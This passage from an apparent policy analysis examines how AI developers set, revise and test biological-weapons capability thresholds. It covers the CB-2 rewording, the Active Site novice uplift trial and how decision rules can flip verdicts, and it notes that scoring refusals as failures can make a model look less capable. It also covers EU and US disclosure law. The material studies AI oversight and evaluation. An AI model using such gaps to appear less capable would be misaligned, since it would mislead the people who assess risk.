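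Anthropic had a good reason for the new score, disclosed that it was new, and kept the pass marks on the old scores. COMPare would have counted the new score as a declared new outcome. But Anthropic explained individual scores this way only for the two results that went against its conclusion, so this review would not have revealed whether flawed grading had also lowered some of Opus 4.8's other scores.

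Passing the automated tests was no longer enough to decide whether Anthropic's next generation of models had crossed a threshold. In the September system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reported scores of 0.81 and 0.87 on the long virology projects and 0.58 on an updated VCT. On the RNA task, the model matched the best people in the American job market. Anthropic still concluded that the model did not cross the CB-2 threshold, because experts who worked with it found weak original ideas, poor strategic judgement, misreadings of the literature and overconfident technical advice.

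Those experts rated the model's help from 0 to 4, where 4 means rare insights comparable to a world-leading expert's. The biologists' median rating was 2. Two chemists compared the model to a knowledgeable expert, and a third gave it 0. The description of a 4 resembles the wording of CB-2, and no expert has yet given a model that rating. But the scoring guide doesn't specify how many experts would have to give a 4 for Anthropic to treat the threshold as crossed.

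A separate exercise tested more directly whether a model can replace scarce expertise. Five PhD biologists, each paired with a specialist in using language models, had 16 hours to plan a defence against an imaginary crop disease. Two of the biologists were plant-disease specialists and three were general microbiologists. Graders could not reliably tell the two groups' submissions apart, and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Anthropic and the firm that ran the exercise agreed that generalists had largely closed the gap with specialists in this scenario, though specialists kept a modest edge in spotting technical problems. With only five teams, the result can be read in several ways. CB-2 also refers to a few hundred world leaders, a higher level of expertise than a PhD in plant disease.

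*Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment, agrees that the model probably does not cross CB-2 but criticises the evidence. It notes that fewer than ten experts may have done the rating, with only three for chemistry, and that no third party had checked the verdict, although outsiders had reviewed other risks. It also estimates that the human participants in the RNA task had two to ten times the model's resources, so the comparison may understate what the model can do.

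Under OpenAI's cyberattack threshold, a test result led directly to a decision. According to Anterola and colleagues, GPT-5.5 completed a simulated attack on a company network in 2 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI classified the model as High for cyber risk, added safeguards and started a restricted-access programme. Mythos Preview completed the same simulation in 6 of 10 attempts, but this triggered nothing under Anthropic's policy, which had no cyber threshold. In biology, by contrast, OpenAI put GPT-5 in the High category without concluding that it had met the category's definition.

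### How the novel-weapons threshold changed

Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, tied the company's decisions to evaluations that it specified in advance and its board approved. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the main commitment was to pause development and deployment if the company could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level.

Anterola and colleagues point out that version 3.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy no longer names the tests that would show a threshold had been passed, and instead calls for "a compelling argument" that the risk has not significantly increased. According to its changelog, Anthropic had already made this change in version 2.0, in October 2024, when it replaced prespecified evaluations with an "affirmative case" that a model is far enough from the threshold. It reasoned that predefined tests might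 miss new risks or be too cautious, and that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve them in advance.

The VCT illustrates the problem, since evaluators now learn little from a mark that once seemed demanding. This is a reason not to keep one set of tests for years, but evaluators could still choose new tests for each model and fix the pass marks before running them.

In March 2025 Anthropic added a threshold for models that could substantially help the weapons programmes of moderately resourced states, the closest predecessor of CB-2. It rewrote the policy as version 3.0 in February 2026. The company now separates what it will do itself from what it recommends for the industry, because it thinks one developer pausing while others continue could leave the world less safe. The requirement for a "strong argument" about novel weapons is now one of the industry recommendations,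 which Anthropic says it cannot promise to follow alone. If a model crosses CB-2, Anthropic plans to extend protections at least as strong as its existing ones to more uses and to advise policymakers on the most worrying threats.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) took effect on 2 April. Anterola and colleagues report that Anthropic conceded that month, in the Opus 4.7 system card, that the wording of the policy's CB-2 threshold, taken "at face value", already applied to many models, because they gave "significant help" to people working on novel weapons. Anthropic called this "a very literal reading" that did not match the risks the policy was meant to address, and said it would probably revise the text.

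Anthropic made the revision in version 3.3 on 26 May. Two days later, it printed the old and new versions side by side in the Opus 4.8 card.

| Element | Version 3.1 | Version 3.3 | Effect on the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help from the model | "significantly help threat actors" | "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that novel weapons require | Harder to cross |
| The people it helps | "moderately resourced expert-backed teams", for example | A well-resourced team, for example with millions of dollars and recent PhDs | Unclear |
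| Scale of harm | "far beyond those of past catastrophes such as COVID-19" | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse | Easier to cross |
| Baseline | Not stated | For example, a world with only the best AI models of 2023 | More definite |

Anthropic called the change a "clarification of the intent of our earlier threshold" and said its past arguments that models fell short of the threshold would still hold under the new wording. In its list of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) wrote that the same edit "revises" the threshold to track the threat more closely.

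There is some support for calling the new wording a clarification. When Anthropic judged Mythos Preview in April, it relied on the model's weaknesses in open-ended scientific reasoning and strategic judgement. Those weaknesses would hardly have mattered if "significantly help" had been the working standard, so the company seems to have been applying something like the new wording before it wrote it down. On the company's own reading, many existing models already met the old wording, which would have made it a poor guide to the danger of a new model. The new wording is also more specific, so critics can now ask whether a particular team could do a particular job without a particular kind of expert.

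The same facts also show that for at least several weeks Anthropic judged its models by a standard other than the one it had published. The remdesivir trial's statisticians proposed a new primary outcome while still blind, whereas Anthropic revised CB-2 after testing its models. It made the change because those models met the literal text, not because of outside evidence.

The new wording may have mattered more for Claude Mythos 5, a later and stronger model. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 did not cross CB-2 but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It added that without safeguards the model "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". This description is close to the first line of the old threshold, although it does not specify the scale of harm. Under the April text, Anthropic would have had to explain why such help did not count.

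The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, a persistent critic, wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the February rewrite had broken promises many people had relied on for important decisions, and that its basic design principle was flexibility. In November he still thought the company judged results against the thresholds by "vibes", meaning that it gathers a lot of data and then decides by feel. But in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) also agreed that Mythos 5.2 did not cross CB-2, and said that the method leads to good decisions most of the time.

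Mowshowitz quotes passages from the Mythos 5.2 card that show steady gains. Graders estimated that teams would have needed 15 working days to reproduce their work on one exercise without the model, compared with 8.4 days for the earlier Opus 5.5. No report had yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. He asked what higher number would have triggered the threshold and doubted that the method would catch a sudden jump in advance.

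### Stronger safeguards without proof

Companies have also taken the more cautious course when results were inconclusive. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 describes uplift trials, red-teaming and automated tests. After these, the company had not established that Opus 4 crossed the threshold, but it could not rule out that the model gave dangerous help. It therefore released Opus 4 under its ASL-3 safeguards, which include filters on dangerous requests and protection against theft of the model.

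OpenAI did much the same with GPT-5. According to Anterola and colleagues, the company said it did "not have definitive evidence" that the model met its High threshold but treated it as High anyway. Both companies chose the less flattering reading of uncertain evidence, just as the invented trial's analysis plan counted missing patients as failures.

Anthropic went further with Mythos 5, restricting access to some research biology that has both peaceful and dangerous uses even though it did not apply the CB-2 label. It kept the same restrictions for Mythos 5.1. At launch, it blocked almost all biology questions for Claude Fable 5, which it released to the general public, according to *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*. According to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable 5.2 still has strong biology safeguards, and biomedical organisations can apply for the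 less restricted Mythos 5.2. By contrast, Anthropic put the less capable Opus 5 in the CB-1 category in July and did not give it the expanded restrictions.

These decisions are evidence against the idea that companies only reinterpret results to avoid safeguards. They also have a drawback, since a filter that stops an attacker can also stop a vaccine researcher. Precaution can benefit a company too, as when blocking biology questions let Anthropic release Fable 5 for other work without first settling how dangerous it was. Once the safeguards are in place, the company has less reason to run the expensive trials that would settle this, and outsiders learn less about what the model can do.

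*Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* makes a related criticism. Anthropic added protections to Mythos 5 without finding that it had crossed CB-2, so the real decisions now happen below the threshold, where the policy gives little guidance. It proposes keeping the top thresholds as red lines and adding warning levels below them, based on how far a model removes particular obstacles. A company that followed this advice would have to say beforehand what each level requires.

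### Silent changes, declared changes and vague thresholds

Anthropic has made its main threshold changes public. The company posts past versions of its policy, many with marked-up comparisons, and gives reasons for each update. It announced beforehand that it would probably reword CB-2, printed the old text beside the new, and listed the change again in August in its *Risk Report* (2026), so critics of the rewording can use the public record to argue against it.

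Anthropic may have changed one threshold without explaining why. For the DNA test in May, it defined "high concern" as a model that could evade every screening method for at least one pathogen. In the September card for Mythos 5.1, the same label required success on every criterion for all 10 pathogens with every method. That card explained that Anthropic had updated the VCT, but not why the DNA threshold had become much harder to reach. Anthropic may have explained this in a card published between the two, or it may have been correcting a badly drafted definition. Mythos 5.1 met all five criteria for one pathogen, which might have counted as high concern under the earlier definition but did not reach even the "low concern" threshold in September. This had little effect on the verdict, because Anthropic does not rely on this test and plans to retire it.

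Anterola and colleagues compared OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's frameworks at a single date, so their paper provides no evidence about whether either company has quietly changed its wording.

Vague thresholds are a bigger problem than unannounced changes to them, and all three companies have vague thresholds. Anthropic says that it cannot tell with confidence whether a model passes CB-1. OpenAI has not yet published a test for its Critical threshold, and Google DeepMind's definition depends on an estimate of expected harm that outsiders would struggle to reproduce. If no particular result would count as crossing a threshold, a company never has to change the threshold to avoid crossing it. Anterola and colleagues worry that a company with a vague threshold can move faster than its rivals while appearing to meet the same commitments.

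Anthropic could identify where it had fallen short of its first policy only because the policy's requirements were specific. In October 2024, after a year under the policy, it published a list of these lapses. It had finished one round of evaluations three days after the three-month deadline and had replaced the placeholder tasks specified for testing autonomy. Some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, and in one domain the tests were not designed to show the required safety margin. The company judged that none of these lapses had posed much risk.

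The policy Anthropic adopted that month doubled the interval between evaluations to six months and replaced the fixed safety margin with an informal estimate. Anthropic argued that the shorter interval had led to rushed tests and that nobody could yet measure the margin reliably, which may well be true. An auditor using COMPare's method could still check the score of 0.77 on the first virology project against the mark of 0.80. For CB-2, the auditor would have a published definition and verdict but no prespecified result to compare them with.

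## Writing an AI-bio evaluation protocol before the results

Evaluators can specify much more in advance than Anthropic did for novel weapons, as a trial by the research nonprofit Active Site shows. In summer 2025 it tested whether AI models help novices with laboratory work, using a procedure borrowed mostly from drug trials. The models were already on the market, so no release depended on the outcome, and the data are well suited to trying out decision rules.

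### A drug trial's procedure in a biology laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial of 153 adults from the Boston area, most of them undergraduates. None had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. Researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet with AI tools blocked. Participants worked alone for eight weeks, in up to 39 four-hour sessions. They received safety training and a goal for each task, but no instructions.

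The five tasks used harmless materials to test the kind of hands-on skills needed to build a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a harmless virus. The primary outcome was the share of each group that completed all three.

The team left a dated trail:

1. Before participants started, it registered the trial on AsPredicted, a website that time-stamps study plans. The registration named the primary outcome and the type of statistical test.
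2. An independent statistician assigned the groups with a program that drew on a public stream of random numbers from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. The team had registered in advance which moments' numbers it would use, so nobody could redraw the groups until they looked convenient, and an outsider can repeat the draw.
3. Participants handed in samples under secret codes. Two couriers who knew the groups collected the samples but had no part in designing the trial, assessing outcomes or analysing data. The assessors received batches that mixed both groups.
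4. After the trial had started but before unblinding, the team registered its statistical analysis plan (SAP) separately. By then it had also written the analysis code.

The participants knew whether they had AI, and their expectations may have affected how hard they worked. The staff who judged and analysed the results stayed blind, so the later date of the SAP is much less worrying than if they had watched the two groups diverge. Outsiders can also check that date, which they could never do for the "analysis plan" in Study 329.

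The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, was one of the funders and had a seat on the advisory board. The team consulted its funders about the design, but the funders had no authority over it.

### What the trial found

The P-values below are one-sided, and the ratio is the success rate with AI divided by the rate without it.

| Outcome, everyone randomised | With AI | Internet only | Ratio (95% interval) | P |
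|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks (primary) | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) | 0.759 |
| Cell culture | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) | 0.059 |
| DNA assembly | 16% | 18% | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) | 0.752 |
| Virus production | 18% | 12% | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) | 0.192 |
| RNA measurement | 10% | 7% | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) | 0.290 |
| Pipetting (warm-up) | 82% | 78% | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) | 0.329 |

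The primary result depends on the nine people who finished, four with AI and five without. If two more people in the AI group had finished, the ratio of completion rates (AI to no AI) would have been 1.18 instead of 0.79. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* says that one or two lucky participants can swing the result.

The cell-culture result depends on which participants are counted. P is 0.059 when everyone randomised is included. It falls to 0.025 among the 128 people who met the attendance rule (in most cases at least 35 of the 39 sessions), of whom 51 of 64 succeeded with AI and 40 of 64 without. The 25 people left out included only four successes, two from each group, so excluding them raised both groups' success rates, but the AI group's more, much as leaving out the drop-outs did in the invented trial. The SAP specified that the main analysis would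 include everyone randomised, so the team could not present the lower P value as its main result. The analysis did not correct for testing four separate tasks, on the grounds that each measured a distinct skill. A Bonferroni correction would have required P to be below 0.0125, and both values are above that.

The team then fitted statistical models that pooled all five tasks, because so few people had completed the harder ones, and labelled this analysis post hoc. Under the chosen model, AI multiplies success on a typical task of this kind by an estimated 1.42, with a 95% credible interval (the range with a 95% probability, under the model, of containing the true value) from 0.74 to 2.62. For the three core tasks together, the estimate was 1.32 (0.69 to 2.35).

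People with AI also got further through the tasks. When the team divided four of the tasks into smaller steps, the AI group was ahead on 21 of the 22 steps. These comparisons are far from independent, because someone who fails an early step cannot reach the later ones, so they are weaker evidence than 22 independent comparisons would be.

### What changed along the way

The team changed its plan several times, and the dates are on record. On the second day, it added an easier pass mark for the pipetting warm-up because too few people were reaching the main tasks. It lowered the required yield in DNA assembly before anyone submitted a sample.

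The most sensitive change came after the last session. The team cut the pass mark for virus production to a fifth of its original level because it had given participants only small amounts of one starting material. It based the new mark on what its own staff could achieve. Virus production is part of the primary outcome, so the change could have affected the main result, but the team was still blinded and could not tell which group the lower mark would help. Staff could have found the problem earlier by attempting the task under the participants' conditions before registration. A protocol can also require results under both the old and new marks whenever a mark changes, as the remdesivir investigators reported both of their outcomes.

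The change of statistical test is easier to overlook. The registration specified a z-test, the same kind as in the drop-out example, but the SAP replaced it with Fisher's exact test, which is more reliable when successes are rare. Both tests lead to the same conclusion for the primary outcome. For cell culture, where successes were common, the z-test would have given P = 0.042, below the team's 0.05 significance level, instead of 0.059. The team therefore lost a significant result by changing the test, and since they made the change blind and for a sound general reason, there is little to object to. Switching from Fisher's exact test to the z-test after unblinding would have looked like p-hacking. Neither P value would have met E9's threshold, which is a one-sided P below 0.025.

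### Why the trial had so little power

A trial's power is its chance of detecting an effect of a given size. Hong and colleagues planned for 90% power, assuming that 18.8% of people would complete the core tasks without AI and 40.4% with it. That required about 75 people per group. Biologists and experienced forecasters, surveyed separately, expected 12% and 27%.

Only 6.6% of participants without AI succeeded. The team calculated that, at that rate, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. To detect an increase from 6.6% to 13.2% with 90% power, it would have needed about 350 people per group, more than four times as many as it had.

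The planners underestimated the difficulty of some tasks and overestimated that of others. They had assumed that 58.5% of the internet group would manage DNA assembly, but 18% did. They had expected cell culture to depend on skills learned from a mentor, but it was the easiest core task. A larger pilot would probably have revealed some of these errors before the team fixed the sample size.

### Three rules for the same data

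Suppose a developer had registered the trial's primary outcome but not the rule for drawing a conclusion from the results. Each of the rules below would have seemed reasonable in advance.

| Rule | Figure from the trial | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The model gives substantial help if the primary outcome is significantly better with AI (P below 0.05) | P = 0.759 | Threshold not crossed |
| The developer can rule out substantial help only if the upper limit of the uplift ratio is below 2 | 2.62 | Cannot be ruled out |
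| The model gives substantial help if the pooled estimate is above 1.25 | 1.42 | Threshold crossed |

A developer that wanted to release without further safeguards could have cited the significance rule, and a critic could have cited the pooled estimate, without either misreporting anything. The developer therefore has to register the decision rule along with the outcome measure.

The rules also create different incentives. Under the significance rule, a small or badly planned trial helps the developer, because weak trials seldom reach significance. With 36% power, a model that doubled the odds of success would pass as harmless nearly two-thirds of the time. Under the upper-limit rule, a small trial leaves a wide interval, so the developer needs a larger one to avoid the safeguards. If AI made no difference and 6.6% of each group succeeded, a trial would need about 460 people per group for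 an 80% chance of bringing the upper limit below 2. The pooled rule uses scarce data well but ignores uncertainty. The estimate of 1.42 is compatible with AI making novices worse, since its interval starts at 0.74.

A rule with a numerical threshold can still leave the developer free to choose which estimate to apply it to. If the upper-limit rule had used 2.5 instead of 2, the developer could have passed by quoting the pooled interval for the core tasks (up to 2.35) or failed by quoting the interval for the primary outcome (up to 2.62). The pooled rule has the same weakness, since a threshold of 1.35 would fall between the two pooled estimates.

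It also matters whether the rule uses a ratio or a difference. The primary result was 1.4 percentage points worse with AI, and the upper limit was 6.9 points better. One of the trial's authors, writing for METR, gives 15 points as an example of a larger uplift that a future trial might find. By that standard the trial rules out substantial help, although the ratio could still be as high as 2.62. When few people succeed without AI, a large ratio can correspond to a small difference. Which measure is better depends on the threat. If thousands of people might try, a rise from 1% to 3% may matter a great deal.

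### What a protocol has to fix

The invented entries below show how a developer might fill in the main choices for an uplift trial and for a benchmark, a fixed set of questions that a model answers by itself.

| Choice | Uplift trial | Benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Threat actor | Adults with at most two weeks of laboratory experience | A novice who asks a model to solve laboratory problems |
| Comparison | Internet access with AI tools blocked | Twenty specialists with the same questions and time limit |
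| Model and safeguards | The version intended for release, filters off; no models added later | The same version, filters off; a refusal leads to a rerun, not a zero |
| Effort to draw out ability | Two days of training in using the model | Three staff for two weeks, with a listed set of tools |
| Attempts | Unlimited for eight weeks | Ten runs; the average score decides |
| Grading | Instruments, or staff who do not know the groups | A fixed answer key; no partial credit |
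| Rule-out mark | Upper limit of the ratio below 2 | Upper limit of the score below the specialists' average |
| Rule-in mark | Otherwise, lower limit of the ratio above 1 | None |
| In between | Stronger safeguards stay on; repeat with 460 people per group | Stronger safeguards stay on until an uplift trial reports |

The rule-in row needs the word "otherwise" because an interval from 1.1 to 1.9 would meet both conditions. By these rules, the Active Site trial, with an interval from 0.24 to 2.62, falls in between.

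If the threat actor is a novice, the protocol needs a definition of "novice" that staff can check. Hong and colleagues limited participants' experience and scored each person's background on a 30-point scale, and 84% scored 10 or less. By contrast, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) relied on self-reported backgrounds. The study, by the data company Scale AI and the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, tested 57 people on eight sets of biology problems at a computer. One person working without AI described drawing on past laboratory experience.

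The definition also limits what the result can show. Active Site supplied a working laboratory and materials, so its trial did not test whether novices could obtain them. It also did not cover teams of experts trying to design a new weapon, which the developers' upper thresholds address. According to METR, a trial with experts would be harder to run because experts are harder to recruit and success in original research is harder to define.

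A protocol should list what the comparison group may use, because blocking AI will become harder and less realistic as search engines build it in. Four of the 76 people in Active Site's internet group admitted to occasionally using AI, and leaving them out changed none of the conclusions.

Benchmark results are usually compared with experts' scores, and the conditions under which the experts were tested matter as much as their qualifications. On a test of practical virology, Zhang and colleagues reported average scores of 5.1% for novices without AI, 27.7% for novices with it and 22.2% for experts without it. But the novices had up to 90 minutes per question, compared with 15 to 30 minutes for the experts, and the extra time may explain some of the AI-assisted novices' lead.

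**Model version and safeguards.** Active Site turned off the filters that block dangerous requests, which suits a test of ability because a determined attacker may get around them. It also let participants use new models as they came out, including GPT-5 in the sixth or seventh week. That is realistic for a study of what AI in general can do, but it doesn't show what any single model can do. A developer needs to know that, so it would have to fix the version.

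Safeguards can also distort benchmark scores. In one long virology exercise, Zhang and colleagues scored refusals as zero, and two of the four models refused most or all of the questions. A low score caused by refusals does not show that a model is unable to answer, so a protocol that counts refusals as failures could let a developer report that a dangerous model lacks the relevant knowledge.

**Effort to draw out ability.** Models often do better with good prompts, more time or extra tools, and people differ in how well they use models. Active Site gave all participants four hours of training, yet 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for the model to examine. In the Scale AI and SecureBio study, models working alone often outscored novices assisted by the same kinds of model. On a molecular biology test, for example, models alone averaged 49.2% and assisted novices averaged 25.3%.

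A benchmark may overstate what a novice would get out of a model, and a trial may understate what a practised user would get. A protocol must specify which kind of user it covers and set the training or staff time accordingly. If it sets no minimum for these, a developer that prefers a low score can stop trying to raise it.

**Number of attempts.** A model that answers a question correctly one time in five has a 67% chance of getting it right at least once in five tries (1 − 0.8⁵). An attacker benefits from the extra tries only if they can tell which answer is right. The relevant score is the best of several tries if they can easily test the answers, and the average if a wrong answer would set them back weeks.

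**Grading.** Written answers leave graders more discretion than Active Site's instruments did, so the protocol should specify who grades, how many people grade each answer, and how they settle disagreements. Mistakes in the test itself can also affect scores. Zhang and colleagues accidentally left a required instruction out of the human version of the virology exercise, so they graded people on seven criteria and models on ten. They disclosed this and warned that the scores were not strictly comparable. A rehearsal with a few people outside the study might have caught the omission.

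**The measure of uplift.** The headline result of the Scale AI and SecureBio study is that novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio. Adjusted accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, or roughly three and a half times. A threshold of a fourfold increase would therefore be met if it applied to the odds, but not if it applied to accuracy.

### When the trial and the benchmark disagree

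The two studies covered overlapping models, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. The novices' scores more than tripled at a computer, but the share who completed the core tasks in the laboratory did not rise, and the pooled estimate of uplift there was modest.

The results need not conflict, because knowing the answer to a laboratory question is different from carrying out the procedure. Both groups in the Active Site trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any AI model. The laboratory trial is closer to the real threat but was too small to exclude a doubling, while the computer study had a clearer result on a less direct measure.

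A developer with both benchmark and trial results could emphasise either one, so its protocol should state which takes precedence. In the invented protocol above, a low benchmark score can rule out concern, but a high score cannot confirm it and leads to a trial. This works only while there are benchmarks that models can fail, and a METR author points out that models now beat experts on most benchmarks.

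### What existing standards require

Neither the Scale AI and SecureBio paper by Zhang and colleagues nor the main reporting standard for such tests requires anyone to set a threshold in advance. Zhang and colleagues mention no registration and do not define how much uplift would count as dangerous. They conclude that developers must either show that their models do not "meaningfully" reduce the difficulty of dangerous biology or add much stronger safeguards, but they leave developers to decide what "meaningfully" requires.

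McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) wrote the reporting standard, *STREAM (ChemBio)*, after consulting 23 experts from governments, companies, universities and civil society. It has 28 criteria for how system cards describe chemical and biological benchmarks, and a report can meet each one fully, partly or not at all. The criteria cover much of the table above, including the model version, the safeguards in force, the prompts and tools, the number of runs, the graders and the human comparison.

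Two STREAM criteria deal with thresholds. To fully meet the first, a developer must report the score ranges that would indicate a dangerous ability or its absence, and state whether it set them before or after the test. To meet the second, it must describe what evidence would have changed its conclusion and state whether it had registered that interpretation, publicly or with a credible third party. A developer can apparently meet both even if it set the ranges after the test and registered nothing, as long as it says so. McCaslin and colleagues recommend setting the ranges beforehand, but they designed STREAM to assess reporting, not the quality of the evaluation. COMPare applied a similar test to journal articles, accepting any change that authors declared.

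Their invented examples show why the details have to come with the mark. In one, a developer registers that a score below 60% would be strong evidence against a dangerous ability. In others, a model has these scores:

| Way of testing | Score | Against a 60% mark |
|---|---|---|
| Average of runs, standard prompts | 47.3% | Ruled out |
| Average of runs, extra software support | 52.6% | Ruled out |
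| Best of five, extra support and longer time limits | 63.7% | Not ruled out |
| Best single run, standard prompts | 68.8% | Not ruled out |

If these were scores on the same test, a developer that had registered only "below 60%" could decide whether its model met that criterion by choosing which row to report. McCaslin and colleagues ask for both average and best scores where relevant, which would let a reader notice the problem but not resolve it.

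The 60% example is also useful because a score above the mark counts only as some evidence of danger and leads to further testing, so the mark can rule out an ability but not confirm it. Another of their examples covers the harder step of combining several tests. A developer tells the British and American government AI institutes in advance that it will raise a model's risk level if at least three of five conditions hold, one of which is an uplift among novices of 30 percentage points or more. The rule is complete, but a model could narrowly miss all five conditions, and the developer should say what happens then.

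### Trials that take longer than releases

The most serious practical objection is time. A benchmark can run within days, and a developer can write its protocol while the model is still in training. The laboratory sessions of Active Site's trial took eight weeks, and the whole project took a team of four more than a year. According to METR, developers usually have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. Four new frontier models came out while the trial was running. The team published its results in February 2026, six months after the last session, and by then Anthropic had moved on from Claude Opus 4 to Opus 4.6.

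The METR author accepts that a trial for every model is infeasible and proposes regular trials, perhaps every six months, each covering several models. Developers would keep using benchmarks for each release, and the trials would show whether the benchmarks were a good guide. If a trial found a problem with a model already on the market, the developer could tighten its safeguards.

Cost seems a manageable obstacle. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million for the virology benchmark VCT and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, another biology benchmark. Most of the cost is fixed, so adding a model is fairly cheap, and companies could share the cost. The author sees a shortage of skilled staff as the greater constraint.

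Evaluating models in repeated rounds also suits prespecification. The organisers could fix the tasks, comparison group and decision rule once, before anyone knew which models would take part, and amend them openly between rounds. No developer could then shape the test around its own model.

The proposal has limits, some of which its author acknowledges. It depends on being able to reverse a release, so it doesn't work for open-weight models, which anyone can download. It also fails if even a few months of misuse could be catastrophic. In those cases the trial has to come before the release, however long it takes.

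Another difficulty is that one trial gives little evidence of how benchmark scores translate into help in the laboratory. Some models in the Active Site trial outscored most virologists on VCT, yet the novices who used the trial's models were no more likely to complete the core tasks. Organisers would need several rounds to learn what a ten-point benchmark gain meant for novices. Until then, developers would be extrapolating from the last trial to stronger models, which can follow quickly. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 within about two months of each other in 2026.

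The protocol can at least limit how far a trial's result is extrapolated. It might state that the result applies to later models only if their benchmark scores are no more than five points above the tested model's, and that any stronger model gets the stricter safeguards until the next round. The five-point limit would be a guess at first, but the developer would have to set it before seeing the scores. The rule would work only if the stricter safeguards already existed. METR's author urges companies to build them before a trial shows they are needed, because the recent filters for dangerous biology probably took months to develop.

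## Lodging the protocol and thresholds with a regulator

Active Site registered its plan on a public website, but an AI developer can't always do that, because some biology tests contain hazardous details and a published test may end up in later models' training data. The developer could instead lodge its protocol and thresholds with a regulator, in a dated filing made before any results exist. Governments in Europe and the United States already make developers disclose how they assess dangerous abilities, but developers disclose their test methods along with the results or not at all.

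### What the law already requires

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models could cause large-scale harm, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon. A company can meet these duties by following the safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which is voluntary and which Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed. The Commission focuses its enforcement for signatories on whether they follow the Code. Signatories send two documents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules.

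One is a framework that covers the company's models in general. It must define measurable "systemic risk tiers", the Code's name for capability thresholds, including at least one that the model has not reached. The company describes the safeguards each tier would require and estimates when it will build a model that passes the highest tier its models have reached so far. The company must approve the framework at least two weeks before release and give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of approval.

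The other is a Model Report, due by the day of release. It explains why the company considers the risk acceptable, how it ran and scored its tests, and how hard it tried to draw out the model's abilities. It also contains all the relevant results, with at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each evaluation. If the AI Office believes the company is acting in good faith, the company can submit the full report up to 15 business days late. It must then send an interim version that justifies the release but doesn't have to include the test results.

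Suppose a new company releases its first model on Wednesday 30 June. The AI Office might receive the thresholds on 23 June and the test methods and results on 21 July. An established company would already have its framework on file, but it can revise the tiers at any time. It must give each revision a version number, a date and an explanation of how and why the text changed. The Code does not require the company to say which test results its staff had seen when they made the change.

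Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to enforce these duties. According to Wilson Sonsini (2026), a law firm, the Office can demand documents, get access to models, order corrective measures and fine a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. In serious cases it can ask a company to withdraw a model. Its preferred first step is a "technical compliance dialogue", an informal discussion with the company.

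California's SB 53 relies on publication. The law, reproduced in the AGORA database of AI laws as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), puts its main duties on developers that have annual revenue above $500 million and train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must publish and comply with a framework that describes how they define and assess their thresholds. If they materially change it, they must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. A developer could therefore loosen a threshold and release a model under the looser version before publishing the change or its justification.

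When it releases a model, the developer must also publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results, which can appear in a system card. About every three months, it sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of the risks from using its models internally. The law does not require developers to file test protocols with anyone.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, copies much of this. California requires a framework to describe how the developer "approaches" its thresholds, while New York requires it to describe "in detail" how the developer handles them (New York State Senate, *Transparency requirements*, 2026). A large developer must also file a disclosure statement before it operates a frontier model in New York (New York State Senate, *Large frontier developer disclosure*, 2026). The statement covers the company's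 names, addresses and owners, but not its tests.

The law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes a provision that may matter more, which creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The office can write regulations, which may include "additional reporting or publication requirements". New York might therefore be able to require developers to lodge protocols and thresholds without another law, though a developer could challenge such a broad reading in court. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, including when a developer breaks its own framework.

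A federal executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that gives the government access to the strongest models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) calls the result a licensing system in practice, because the Commerce Department used export controls in June to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July. In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether companies also hand over their thresholds or protocols.

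| | Thresholds | Test protocol | Results | Who can check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code | To the AI Office, at the latest about a week before release | With the results | By release, or up to 15 business days later | The AI Office, with access to models and power to fine |
| California SB 53 | Published; reasons for changes within 30 days | Not required | Published summary at release | The state, after publication |
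| New York RAISE Act, from 2027 | Published | Not required, but the new office may add duties | Published summary before release | The attorney general and the new office |
| US voluntary framework | Unknown | Unknown | The government gets the model up to 30 days before release | Federal officials |

### Who has proposed more, and who is against it

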